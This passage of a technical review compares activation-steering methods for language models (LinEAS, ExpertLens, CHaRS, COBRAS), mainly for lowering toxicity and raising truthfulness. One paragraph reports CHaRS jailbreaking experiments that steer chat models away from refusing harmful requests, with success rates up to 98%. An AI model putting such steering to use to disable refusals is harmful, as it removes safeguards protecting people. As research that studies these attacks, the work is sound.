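| About 1% | Similar to all | Similar to all | Lower than with all | Higher than with all |

With 1,024 sentences, steering between 1% and 5% of the units gave similar results.

The improvement in perplexity and MMLU supports the idea that an unrestricted fit makes many unnecessary changes. But steering every unit had raised perplexity by only 0.16 and lowered MMLU accuracy by only 0.7 points, so there was little loss to recover.

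Changing 1% of the units is enough, but this doesn't mean that toxicity is located in them, because the change alters the input of every later layer and so affects many other units. The choice of units may also be partly arbitrary. If two units always have equal activations and equal effects on later layers, a penalty on the sum of absolute changes is the same whether the fit moves one of them, the other, or both by half as much. Small differences between samples could then determine which unit it selects.

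One could check this by comparing the units chosen in different runs. Two random selections of 1,000 units out of 100,000 would share only about 10, so even moderate overlap would be easy to recognise. The preprint does not report how much the three runs overlapped.

### Do different concepts use the same layers?

Rodríguez and colleagues also examined which layers of Gemma2-2B sparse LinEAS maps steer. They fitted maps for the five concepts in the composition test and averaged each layer's share of the steered units over the concepts. In the normalisation layers after the feed-forward blocks, the steered units were concentrated at positions 14 to 16 when the penalty favoured a few units within each layer, and at positions 5, 8 and 9 when it favoured keeping or dropping whole layers.

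Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that some layer positions are crucial whatever the concept. The consistency across concepts is evidence of a pattern, and the normalisation layers after attention gave similar results. But the preferred positions changed with the penalty, so they depend on the penalty as well as the model.

Another possible explanation is that all five maps start from the same general sentences. Each map therefore has to correct whatever distinguishes these sentences from vivid, specific ones, and layers that respond to this difference would appear in every map.

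The loss may also favour certain layers, because it gives more weight to large activations and because an early map can lower the distances in later layers too. A direct test would be to steer only layers 14 to 16 and compare the result with steering other groups of three layers.

### Do similar concepts have similar maps?

If maps reflect meaning, the map for "cat" should resemble the map for "dog" more than the map for "train". Rodríguez and colleagues tested this with MEN, a collection of 3,000 word pairs that people have rated for similarity. They trained a LinEAS map on Gemma2-2B for each of the 94 concepts in 83 of these pairs. For each pair, they measured how similar the two maps' shifts were and how similar their slopes were, then correlated each measure with the human ratings.

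They call the correlation strong but give its values only in plots. Sparse maps agreed with people better than maps without a penalty. Results were best for the shifts with λ₁ = 10⁻³ and λ_G = 10⁻⁴, and for the slopes with λ₁ = 10⁻⁴ and no group penalty.

With only 83 pairs, the correlation estimates are imprecise. A correlation of 0.6, for example, would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.44 to 0.72, and that is probably too narrow because it treats the pairs as independent, although many concepts appear in more than one. Rodríguez and colleagues also compared the penalty settings on the same pairs, so the highest correlation is probably somewhat overestimated. They could have avoided this by choosing the setting on half of the pairs and measuring the correlation on the rest.

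The result also has a simpler possible explanation. Sentences about cats and dogs share many words, such as "fur" and "owner", and similar sentences produce similar activations. Any method that summarises how a concept's sentences differ from general text should therefore give similar summaries for similar concepts. Comparing the maps with differences of means, or with the vocabulary overlap between the fitting sentences, would show whether transport adds anything.

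The MEN test compares the maps, not the steered model's behavior. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) tests behavior by having people and steered Gemma2 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters judge which of several concepts are alike in size or in kind. The models' accuracy varied widely between steering methods. A map could match human ratings well and still be poor at changing such judgments, so the two tests complement each other.

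### ExpertLens and neurons that recognise a concept

*Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2025), from another group at Apple, is a larger study of MEN. It introduced a method now known as ExpertLens, which identifies expert neurons, whose activations distinguish sentences that contain a concept from sentences that don't, and does not fit transport maps.

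For each concept, the method takes 400 sentences that contain it and 1,000 that don't, and ranks them all by each unit's activation. Average precision (AP) is high when the sentences with the concept rank near the top, and equals 1 when they all rank above the others. A unit counts as an expert for the concept if its AP exceeds a threshold. The similarity of two concepts is the number of experts they share divided by the number that belong to either.

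Fedzechkina and colleagues applied this to Pythia, a family of open language models, and compared the results with human ratings of 1,000 MEN pairs.

| Measure | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Shared experts, 70 million parameters | 0.70 |
| Shared experts, 1 billion parameters | 0.77 |
| Shared experts, 12 billion parameters | 0.79 |
| Word embeddings from the same models | 0.25 at best |
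| Agreement between people | 0.84 |

The experts come close to human agreement. The comparison with embeddings is less impressive than it looks because each embedding is a vector for a single word, while the experts draw on hundreds of sentences. Averaging a layer's activations over those sentences would be a fairer baseline.

Broad concepts also shared experts with narrower ones. Of the units that were experts for all of "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah", 42% were also experts for "animal". Across ten such groups, the share ranged from 32% to 76%, compared with less than 15% in each of two baselines.

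In a pilot study on GPT-2, an older language model, Fedzechkina and colleagues drew eight samples of sentences and found that the resulting expert sets overlapped by about 80%. The sparse LinEAS maps still need this kind of stability check.

High correlations for experts do not directly imply high correlations for transport maps, because AP and transport measure different things. In an invented example, each unit has four activations on general text and four on text about dogs.

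| Unit | General text | Text about dogs | Transport shift | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| B | 0, 10, 20, 30 | 3, 13, 23, 33 | 3 | 0.71 |
| C | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | −4 | 0.37 |

Unit A is a perfect expert but barely moves. Unit C separates the two kinds of text just as well, but in the other direction, so at a threshold of 0.5 it doesn't count as an expert.

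A sparsity penalty could reverse the order of importance. Suppose we fit only a shift β to a unit with difference of means d, and minimise (d − β)² + λ₁|β|. The best shift is zero once λ₁ reaches 2|d|, which would happen at λ₁ = 0.08 for unit A and at λ₁ = 6 for unit B.

The expert results show that the activations of single units, taken together, contain enough information to reproduce much of human similarity judgment. This makes the LinEAS result on MEN more plausible. They don't show that the units with the largest transport parameters carry this information. They also don't show what the model uses it for, because Fedzechkina and colleagues did not change any activations. Det-zero induced concepts by intervening on experts, but it did not fit transport maps.

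### Testing a causal reading

To show that the units selected by sparse LinEAS matter more than others, one would steer different sets of units and compare the results.

| Units steered | In the LinEAS preprint? | Meaning if toxicity falls as far as with all units |
|---|---|---|
| The selected 1% | Yes | These units are enough |
| A random 1% | No | The selection may not matter |
| The other 99% | No | The selected units are not necessary |

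The maps should be retrained for each set, because maps fitted jointly depend on one another. A random set should contain as many units from each layer as the selected set, with similar spreads of activation. Otherwise it might fail to reduce toxicity only because its units lie in less useful layers. Several random sets are needed to measure how much the results vary. Measuring perplexity on ordinary text would reveal sets that reduce toxicity by breaking the model.

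If steering the selected units reduces toxicity, while steering random units or the remaining 99% doesn't, that would be good evidence that the selected units control toxicity when steered. They might still not be what makes the unsteered model toxic. One could test this by giving the selected units the activations they have on toxic text while the model reads harmless text, and checking whether its continuations become more toxic. Maiorca's experiment with inverted removal maps, which add a concept to pictures, is related but doesn't isolate a small set of units.

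Rodriguez and colleagues have published the LinEAS code, so other researchers can run these controls. The reported time for one fit with 32 sentences is 564 seconds, so training maps for 20 random sets would take about three hours.

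## Transporting units jointly with clusters and other multivariate maps

AcT and LinEAS fit a separate line to every unit, so they can correct how often a unit takes each value, but not which values occur together across units.

Suppose two units take the values +1 and −1 independently on source texts, so the pairs (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) are equally common. On target texts the two units always agree, so only (1, 1) and (−1, −1) occur. In both sets, each unit is +1 half of the time. The line fitted to each unit therefore has ω = 1 and β = 0, so steering changes nothing at any strength. The difference of means is also zero.

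Yet the joint distributions differ. Half of the source pairs have to move a squared distance of 4 to reach a target pair, so the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the joint distributions is 2, although it is 0 for each unit separately. This difference can affect later layers. For example, a unit in the next layer that computes max(0, a₁ − a₂) outputs 2 on a quarter of the source texts and 0 on all target texts. Linear-AcT could correct this unit's output, because its map for the unit would have ω = 0. Steering many layers may therefore correct some of the errors that per-unit maps leave.

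### Why joint maps need more data

Each steered layer of Gemma2-2B has 2,304 units. Fitting a separate line for each unit takes two numbers per unit, or 4,608 in total. Describing how pairs of units vary together takes another 2.65 million. The 700 source sentences in the football experiment vary around their mean in at most 699 directions, so they contain no information about variation in the other 1,605. Dependence among larger groups of units is even harder to estimate. If each unit is either high or low, ten units have 1,024 possible combinations and twenty have more than a million. Sorting, which gives the optimal pairing for a single unit, also no longer works because vectors have no natural order.

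An affine map m_b + A(x − m_a), such as MiMiC's, can match the target's full covariance if the matrix A mixes the units suitably, but A must be estimated from the same few samples. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, consider such covariance estimates noisy and computationally intensive to use. As a compromise, their method, CHaRS, moves whole vectors but estimates only the means of a few clusters.

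### How clustered transport works

CHaRS is based on the idea that a concept can take several forms. Toxic comments, for example, include insults, threats and obscenities. A single vector moves the activations of all three in the same way, even if they lie in different regions.

The method first uses k-means to split the source vectors and the target vectors into K clusters each. K-means assigns every vector to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats. Source cluster i has centroid a_i and contains a share p_i of the source vectors, and target cluster j has centroid b_j and contains a share q_j of the target vectors.

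A transport plan then pairs the clusters. Its entry P_ij is the share of all the mass that goes from source cluster i to target cluster j, so row i adds up to p_i and column j to q_j. Entropy-regularised transport chooses the plan that minimises

Σ P_ij ‖a_i − b_j‖² + ε Σ P_ij log P_ij.

The first term favours short moves and the second favours spreading the mass. With a small ε, the plan sends each cluster to a few nearby ones, whereas a large ε spreads each cluster's mass over almost all the target clusters.

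The solution always has the form P_ij = u_i K_ij v_j, with K_ij = exp(−‖a_i − b_j‖²/ε). Sinkhorn's algorithm finds the factors u_i and v_j by turns. Starting with every v_j equal to 1, it sets

u_i = p_i / Σ_j K_ij v_j,

which makes the rows add up correctly, then

v_j = q_j / Σ_i K_ij u_i,

which makes the columns add up but slightly disturbs the rows. Repeating the two steps brings both sets of sums as close to their required values as one likes.

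Each source cluster receives one displacement, from its centroid to the average of the target centroids that the plan pairs it with:

D_i = (1/p_i) Σ_j P_ij b_j − a_i.

In one example, the source centroids are (0, 0) and (4, 0) with shares 0.75 and 0.25, and the target centroids are (0, 2) and (4, 2) with equal shares. Optimal transport without regularisation moves a share of 0.5 from the first cluster to (0, 2) and the remaining 0.25 to (4, 2), so the cluster's average destination is (1.33, 2). The second cluster moves entirely to (4, 2). The two clusters' displacements are therefore (1.33, 2) and (0, 2).

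When the model runs, a Gaussian kernel decides how much of each displacement a token receives. In the released code, a token with activation vector x gives cluster i the weight

w_i(x) = p_i s_i / Σ_l p_l s_l, where s_i = exp(−‖x − a_i‖² / (σh)).

Here h is the median squared distance from x to the centroids, and the bandwidth σ sets how strongly the weights favor nearby clusters. CHaRS multiplies Σ w_i(x) D_i by a strength and adds the result to the token's activations.

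A token at (4, 10) is nearer to the second centroid but far from both. With σ = 1, the weights are 0.72 and 0.28, and the token moves by (0.96, 2). With σ = 0.1, the weights are 0.38 and 0.62, and the token moves by (0.50, 2).

### CHaRS against Linear-AcT

Abdullaev and colleagues fitted CHaRS sequentially and repeated the toxicity test from the AcT paper on three models. CHaRS-PCT is a low-dimensional variant.

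| Model and method | Toxic, classifier (%) | Toxic, judge (%) | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, no steering | 2.93 ± 0.52 | 10.77 | 14.40 | 53.0 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.67 ± 0.05 | 4.60 | 14.62 | 51.8 |
| CHaRS | 0.53 ± 0.12 | 3.63 | 15.06 | 50.7 |
| CHaRS-PCT | 0.57 ± 0.05 | 3.47 | 15.17 | 50.2 |
| Llama3-8B, no steering | 4.80 ± 0.57 | 14.60 | 9.17 | 65.5 |
| Linear-AcT | 1.93 ± 0.39 | 7.73 | 9.32 | 64.6 |
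| CHaRS | 1.23 ± 0.12 | 4.80 | 9.85 | 64.5 |
| CHaRS-PCT | 1.17 ± 0.05 | 4.47 | 9.79 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no steering | 3.43 ± 0.52 | 10.27 | 10.13 | 74.3 |
| Linear-AcT | 1.80 ± 0.51 | 6.10 | 10.36 | 73.7 |
| CHaRS | 1.03 ± 0.19 | 4.97 | 10.61 | 73.4 |
| CHaRS-PCT | 1.07 ± 0.12 | 4.37 | 10.51 | 73.3 |

The classifier measured 21% less toxicity with CHaRS than with Linear-AcT on Gemma, 36% less on Llama and 43% less on Qwen. The Gemma scores overlap, but the other two gaps are substantial. CHaRS also raised Wikipedia perplexity two to four and a half times as much as Linear-AcT did, and MMLU accuracy was lower on every model. These results slightly contradict the claim by Abdullaev and colleagues that CHaRS does not reduce general language ability relative to Linear-AcT or the unsteered model. Some of the reduction in toxicity may therefore come from stronger steering.

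The comparison also leaves out Mean-AcT, which adds only the difference of means. CHaRS does the same when each side has one cluster, so comparing the two methods would show what the clusters contribute.

The jailbreaking experiments do include a one-cluster baseline. They steer chat models away from refusing harmful requests and measure the success rate on 104 held-out requests. When the method added its displacement at one layer, clustering raised the success rate on all seven models. On Gemma2-9B, it rose from 91% (95 requests) to 98% (102 requests). But for the two models with a published sweep over 1 to 15 clusters, the reported rate is the best in the sweep, so some of the gain may be due to chance.

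A further test on Qwen2.5-7B compared ways of pairing the clusters. With the best number of clusters for each method, optimal transport succeeded on 99 requests and pairing each cluster with its nearest neighbour succeeded on 98, compared with 95 for a single cluster. Optimal transport did best with five clusters, where nearest-neighbour pairing succeeded on only 80 requests. Optimal transport may therefore be less sensitive to the number of clusters, but a difference of one request is no evidence that its best result is better.

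44 people compared FLUX.1 Dev pictures steered with CHaRS and with Linear-AcT. For cyberpunk, they preferred CHaRS in 54% of choices for matching the style and 60% for keeping the content. For sketches, they preferred it in 79% and 63%, respectively.

The vectors b_j − a_i between K source and K target centroids vary around their mean in at most 2K − 2 dimensions, or six out of thousands with four clusters. CHaRS-PCT therefore keeps only the mean and the main directions of variation. It did about as well as CHaRS on toxicity, so the discarded directions evidently mattered little. Abdullaev and colleagues also tried giving each cluster its own spread in every unit and saw no improvement, possibly because they had too few samples to estimate the spreads.

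### The displacements average to the difference of means

Makarov (2026) showed in *One Vector or Many?* that the displacements in clustered transport, weighted by cluster size, average to the difference of means, which is the ordinary steering vector. This holds for any transport plan.

The proof takes three steps. Multiplying D_i by p_i cancels the division by p_i, so

Σ_i p_i D_i = Σ_i Σ_j P_ij b_j − Σ_i p_i a_i.

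The entries in column j of the plan add up to q_j, so the first term equals Σ_j q_j b_j. Each centroid is the mean of its cluster, and averaging cluster means in proportion to cluster size gives the mean of the whole set. Therefore

Σ_i p_i D_i = m_b − m_a.

In the example, the source mean is (1, 0) and the target mean is (2, 2), so the difference is (1, 2). Changing the plan changes the two displacements but not their weighted average.

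| Plan | Displacement, first cluster | Displacement, second cluster | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | (1.33, 2) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) |
| ε = 12, the median cost | (1.48, 2) | (−0.43, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Fully blurred | (2, 2) | (−2, 2) | (1, 2) |

For a token x, it follows that

Σ_i w_i(x) D_i − (m_b − m_a) = Σ_i (w_i(x) − p_i) D_i.

If a token's routing weights equal the cluster sizes, the right-hand side is zero and the token moves by exactly the difference of means. The plan can therefore affect only tokens whose routing weights differ from the cluster sizes.

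Clusters can move activations in the two-unit example, even though the difference of means is zero. With one source cluster for each of the four pairs, a sharp plan leaves (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in place. It splits (1, −1) equally between the two targets, whose average is (0, 0). The units now agree, but neither unit is ever 0 in the target. Averaging destinations can put a vector between two clusters. If the routing ignored distance, the four displacements would cancel and no activation would move.

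### Eight tests of CHaRS against Mean-AcT

In the CHaRS code for toxicity, the default settings keep the routing weights very close to the cluster sizes. The code clusters activations averaged over whole texts, uses K = 4 and σ = 1, and sets ε to the median cost. On Gemma-2-2B and IBM's Granite-3.1-2B, Makarov found that the median token's distance from the source mean was 1.8 to 3.6 times the distance between the two centroids farthest apart. All four centroids are about equally far from such a token, just as the two centroids are from the token at (4, 10). The average push differed from the difference of means by only 0.7% to 2.7% of its length.

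To test whether this small difference affects the generated text, Makarov ran the code released with CHaRS at every layer of both models, with maps fitted on 2,000 toxic and 2,000 harmless comments. The models continued 3,000 prompts from the more toxic part of RealToxicityPrompts, always choosing the most likely next token. The classifier toxic-bert estimated the probability that each continuation was toxic, and another language model was used to measure perplexity.

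A comparison may find no significant difference just because it has too little data. An equivalence test is stricter because it requires the whole interval of plausible differences to fit within a margin. Makarov set the margins at ±10% for toxicity and ±2% for perplexity before the run, but didn't register them publicly. The table shows the results for CHaRS relative to Mean-AcT, with 90% intervals.

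| Model and strength | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 0.5 | −1.6 (−5.0 to 1.9) | −0.1 (−0.6 to 0.4) |
| Gemma, 1 | −0.8 (−5.6 to 3.9) | −0.3 (−0.9 to 0.3) |
| Granite, 0.5 | 3.1 (−0.1 to 6.3) | −0.2 (−0.9 to 0.4) |
| Granite, 1 | 1.2 (−3.1 to 5.7) | 0.2 (−0.6 to 0.9) |

All eight intervals lie within the margins, so CHaRS and Mean-AcT were equivalent in every test. Steering a single layer gave similar results. At strength 2, the default map and the difference of means produced identical continuations for about half the prompts.

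CHaRS showed no advantage over Linear-AcT in these runs either. That result is weaker, since Makarov did not test those two for equivalence, and the runs differed from the original experiments in their decoding and classifier. Steering also damaged the model more in these runs, raising Gemma's perplexity on ordinary human-written text by about a quarter at full strength, compared with published increases of 1.5% to 7.2% on Wikipedia.

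The tests do not cover Llama3-8B or Qwen2.5-7B, where CHaRS had its largest reported gains, or jailbreaking, which used clusters of last-token activations. For toxicity at the default settings, however, the identity is a reason to expect the same result on other models if their tokens also lie far from the clusters of text averages.

### Clustering single tokens

The identity also suggests how to build a clustered map that differs from the difference of means. Makarov fitted one to individual tokens, up to 16 per comment, which gave about 30,000 source and 30,000 target vectors. The map has 32 clusters, a sharp plan and σ = 0.1, and acts on one middle layer.

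At strength 3, adding the difference of means removed 85% of the toxicity on Gemma and 76% on Granite. The token-level map left 37% to 39% less toxicity than the difference of means did on Gemma and 51% to 61% less on Granite, depending on the random start of k-means. In the main run, 50 of the 3,000 continuations on Gemma were clearly toxic with the difference of means and 26 with the token-level map. On Granite, the counts were 128 and 30. At strength 1, the two methods did not differ significantly.

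Toxic-bert was trained on the same collection of comments that supplied the fitting data, so the map may partly remove whatever this classifier detects. Makarov therefore also scored the text with two other classifiers, one trained on offensive tweets and one on ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly implicit hate speech. The table shows the toxicity of the text produced with each map, relative to the difference of means at the same strength. An asterisk marks differences that remain significant after correction for the number of tests.

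| Map and classifier | Gemma, strength 2 (%) | Gemma, strength 3 (%) | Granite, strength 2 (%) | Granite, strength 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level, toxic-bert | −16* | −39* | −29* | −61* |
| Token-level, offensive tweets | −3 | −9* | −7* | −18* |
| Token-level, ToxiGen | −12 | −21 | −28* | −56* |
| Nearly constant, toxic-bert | −22* | −30* | −14* | −29* |

On Granite, the token-level map scores better on all three classifiers. On Gemma, the tweet classifier shows this advantage only at strength 3, and the ToxiGen classifier doesn't show it at all. The map may mainly suppress profanity and slurs on Gemma. There were also no held-out prompts, because pilot runs on the same 3,000 prompts helped to choose the settings.

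At equal strength, the token-level map produced somewhat less fluent text than the difference of means, and on Granite its median perplexity was 17% higher at strength 3. But the difference of means needs a strength of about 3.7 on Gemma and 4.4 on Granite to match that toxicity, and the token-level map's perplexity is then 7% lower on Gemma and 12.5% lower on Granite. This gain roughly halves when toxicity is matched using JEV, a commercial judge model. With either method, steering at strength 3 also made text less fluent on prompts that were not toxic to begin with, raising perplexity by 23% to 37%.

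The map moved toxic words only 1% to 6% further along the difference of means than adding that vector would, and it moved punctuation and function words such as "the" 11% to 17% less far than the vector would. It also moved each token in its own direction perpendicular to the difference of means.

### How much comes from treating tokens differently?

The last row of the table shows a control that uses the same clusters and plan. Its routing is very wide and ignores cluster sizes, so every token receives roughly the same shift, the unweighted average of the displacements. In the two-cluster example, that average is (0.67, 2), while the difference of means is (1, 2).

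This nearly constant map also left about 30% less toxicity than the difference of means at strength 3. Its push was 4% to 10% longer along the difference of means and pointed in a slightly different direction. On Gemma, the token-level map did not leave significantly less toxicity than the control, though its text was more fluent at equal toxicity. On Granite, it left clearly less toxicity. Much of the gain on Gemma may therefore come from a better single vector. Makarov did not test this directly, which could be done, for example, by giving every token the token-level map's average push.

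The token-level map needs a sharp plan. With ε set to the median cost, as in the CHaRS code, and nothing else changed, the map reduced text to repeated fragments at strength 3. The fully blurred plan in the earlier table suggests why. Its displacements, (2, 2) and (−2, 2), move both clusters toward the same point, so they have large sideways parts in opposite directions. Wide routing averages these parts out, but narrow routing applies them to the tokens. Makarov measured sideways pushes about twice as long with the blurred plan, but did not test whether they cause the breakdown.

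The breakdown was visible in the share of distinct four-word sequences but not in the toxicity scores or perplexity. On Gemma, that share fell to 0.53, compared with about 0.9 with the difference of means. Perplexity on Gemma fell from 7.0 to 6.5 between strengths 2 and 3, even though the text got worse.

### Steering compressed models

Developers often quantise a model before deployment, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. This changes the activations slightly, so a map fitted before quantisation might no longer suit them. Makarov tested two common schemes, INT8, which uses eight bits per weight, and NF4, which uses four.

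At strength 3, the token-level map removed 88% to 92% of the quantised models' toxicity across both quantisation methods. It left 29% to 46% less toxicity than the difference of means did on Gemma, and 56% to 60% less on Granite. On NF4, refitting the map on the quantised model did not reduce toxicity significantly more than reusing the original map. Based on the 95% intervals, any extra toxicity from reusing the map is at most 14% of the toxicity that the difference of means leaves.

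The identity explains part of this stability, because the average push follows the difference of means as long as the routing weights stay near the cluster sizes. When Makarov refitted maps with σ = 1, NF4 moved both the average push and the difference of means by 11% to 13% of their length, and INT8 moved them by 2% to 3%. Maps that ignore cluster sizes don't have this link to the difference of means, and just restarting k-means with another random seed moved their average push by 12% to 29%.

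NF4 also made the unsteered models more toxic, by 12% on Granite and 8% on Gemma, though the Gemma increase was not significant after correction. Anyone who compresses a steered model should therefore remeasure its toxicity, even if the map still works.

### Moving activations around a sphere

AcT and CHaRS both move activations in straight lines, which generally changes the length of the activation vector. For example, the midpoint between (10, 0) and (0, 10) is (5, 5), which has length 7.1 instead of 10. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the last-token vectors of a given layer have nearly constant length, with a standard deviation of 2.5% to 7.3% of the mean in four models. Its method, COBRAS, therefore treats activations as points on a sphere and moves them along the surface. In the example, the halfway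 point would be (7.1, 7.1), which still has length 10.

The method is named after the Schrödinger bridge, which is defined relative to particles moving at random over the sphere. The bridge is the random motion closest to this one among all those that start with the distribution of undesired activations and end with the distribution of desired ones. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

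With finite samples, the problem again reduces to entropy-regularised transport, but between individual activations instead of cluster centroids. The cost is the squared distance along the sphere. Sinkhorn's algorithm gives one factor for each undesired sample and one for each desired sample, like the u_i and v_j above.

At run time, COBRAS weights the samples using these factors and each sample's distance from the current activation. The steering direction is a weighted average of the directions toward desired samples minus a weighted average of those toward undesired ones. COBRAS takes a small step in this direction along the surface, recalculates the direction and repeats, so the path can bend as the neighbouring samples change, whereas an AcT path is straight and fixed from the start.

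Two further factors set the size of the steps. One shrinks them when the activation already points toward the desired mean. The other is a support gate, which checks whether a prompt resembles the fitting data at all. It ranks the prompt against a held-out reference set by how far it lies from the samples. If r is the share of reference prompts that lie closer, and p is a threshold that the user picks, the gate is

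g = min(1, (1 − r)/(1 − p)).

With p = 0.9, a prompt with r = 0.95 receives half the usual strength, and one farther away than every reference prompt receives none. The gate described earlier for LinEAS instead estimates whether a token shows the unwanted behaviour.

Dalili and colleagues tested COBRAS on four models against seven steering methods, including Linear-AcT and MiMiC. They measured truthfulness with the same true-times-informative score on TruthfulQA as Skifstad and colleagues. They measured toxicity with the 0-to-1 score from Perspective API, a public classifier.

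| Model | Measure | No steering | MiMiC | Linear-AcT | Best of the other five | COBRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | True × informative (%) | 29.1 | 32.9 | 40.0 | 37.9 | 40.3 |
| Mistral-7B | True × informative (%) | 36.9 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 65.2 | 66.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B | True × informative (%) | 43.0 | 52.8 | 51.0 | 63.5 | 68.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | True × informative (%) | 64.8 | 62.5 | 67.0 | 69.2 | 69.7 |
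| Falcon-7B | Toxicity | 0.255 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| Mistral-7B | Toxicity | 0.207 | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.099 | 0.096 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Toxicity | 0.218 | 0.198 | 0.199 | 0.123 | 0.107 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Toxicity | 0.194 | 0.176 | 0.181 | 0.119 | 0.114 |

COBRAS had the best average truthfulness on all four models and the lowest toxicity on three. On Falcon, CAA reduced toxicity further, but its output had a perplexity of 76, compared with 15 for COBRAS. The lead in truthfulness is clearly larger than the variation between runs only on Llama. On Mistral, COBRAS raised the share of true answers from 42% to 85% but lowered the share of informative ones from 95% to 80%, a trade-off that the truthfulness score doesn't show.

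Linear-AcT lowered toxicity by 6% to 9%, far less than in the experiments of Rodríguez and colleagues. COBRAS acts on a single layer, and if Linear-AcT was also applied to a single layer here, it lost the cumulative effect of steering dozens of layers. MiMiC did no better than Linear-AcT overall, so in this test matching the full covariance brought no consistent gain over using a separate linear map for each unit.

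Moving along the sphere seems to help. When Dalili and colleagues replaced the spherical geometry with straight-line geometry on Llama, results got worse on TruthfulQA and on tasks unrelated to the fitting data. The support gate is probably the more useful addition, because it preserves abilities that steering would otherwise damage and also works with other methods. A simpler gate based on nearest neighbours brought accuracy under CAA and two other steering methods close to the unsteered level on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Across these methods and COBRAS, the simpler gate lowered truthfulness by 1.8 to 4.5 points.

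COBRAS slows generation by 32% because, for every token, it computes distances to all the stored samples at each step. Keeping a quarter of the samples and taking two steps reduces the slowdown to 7% but lowers truthfulness by 1.8 points.
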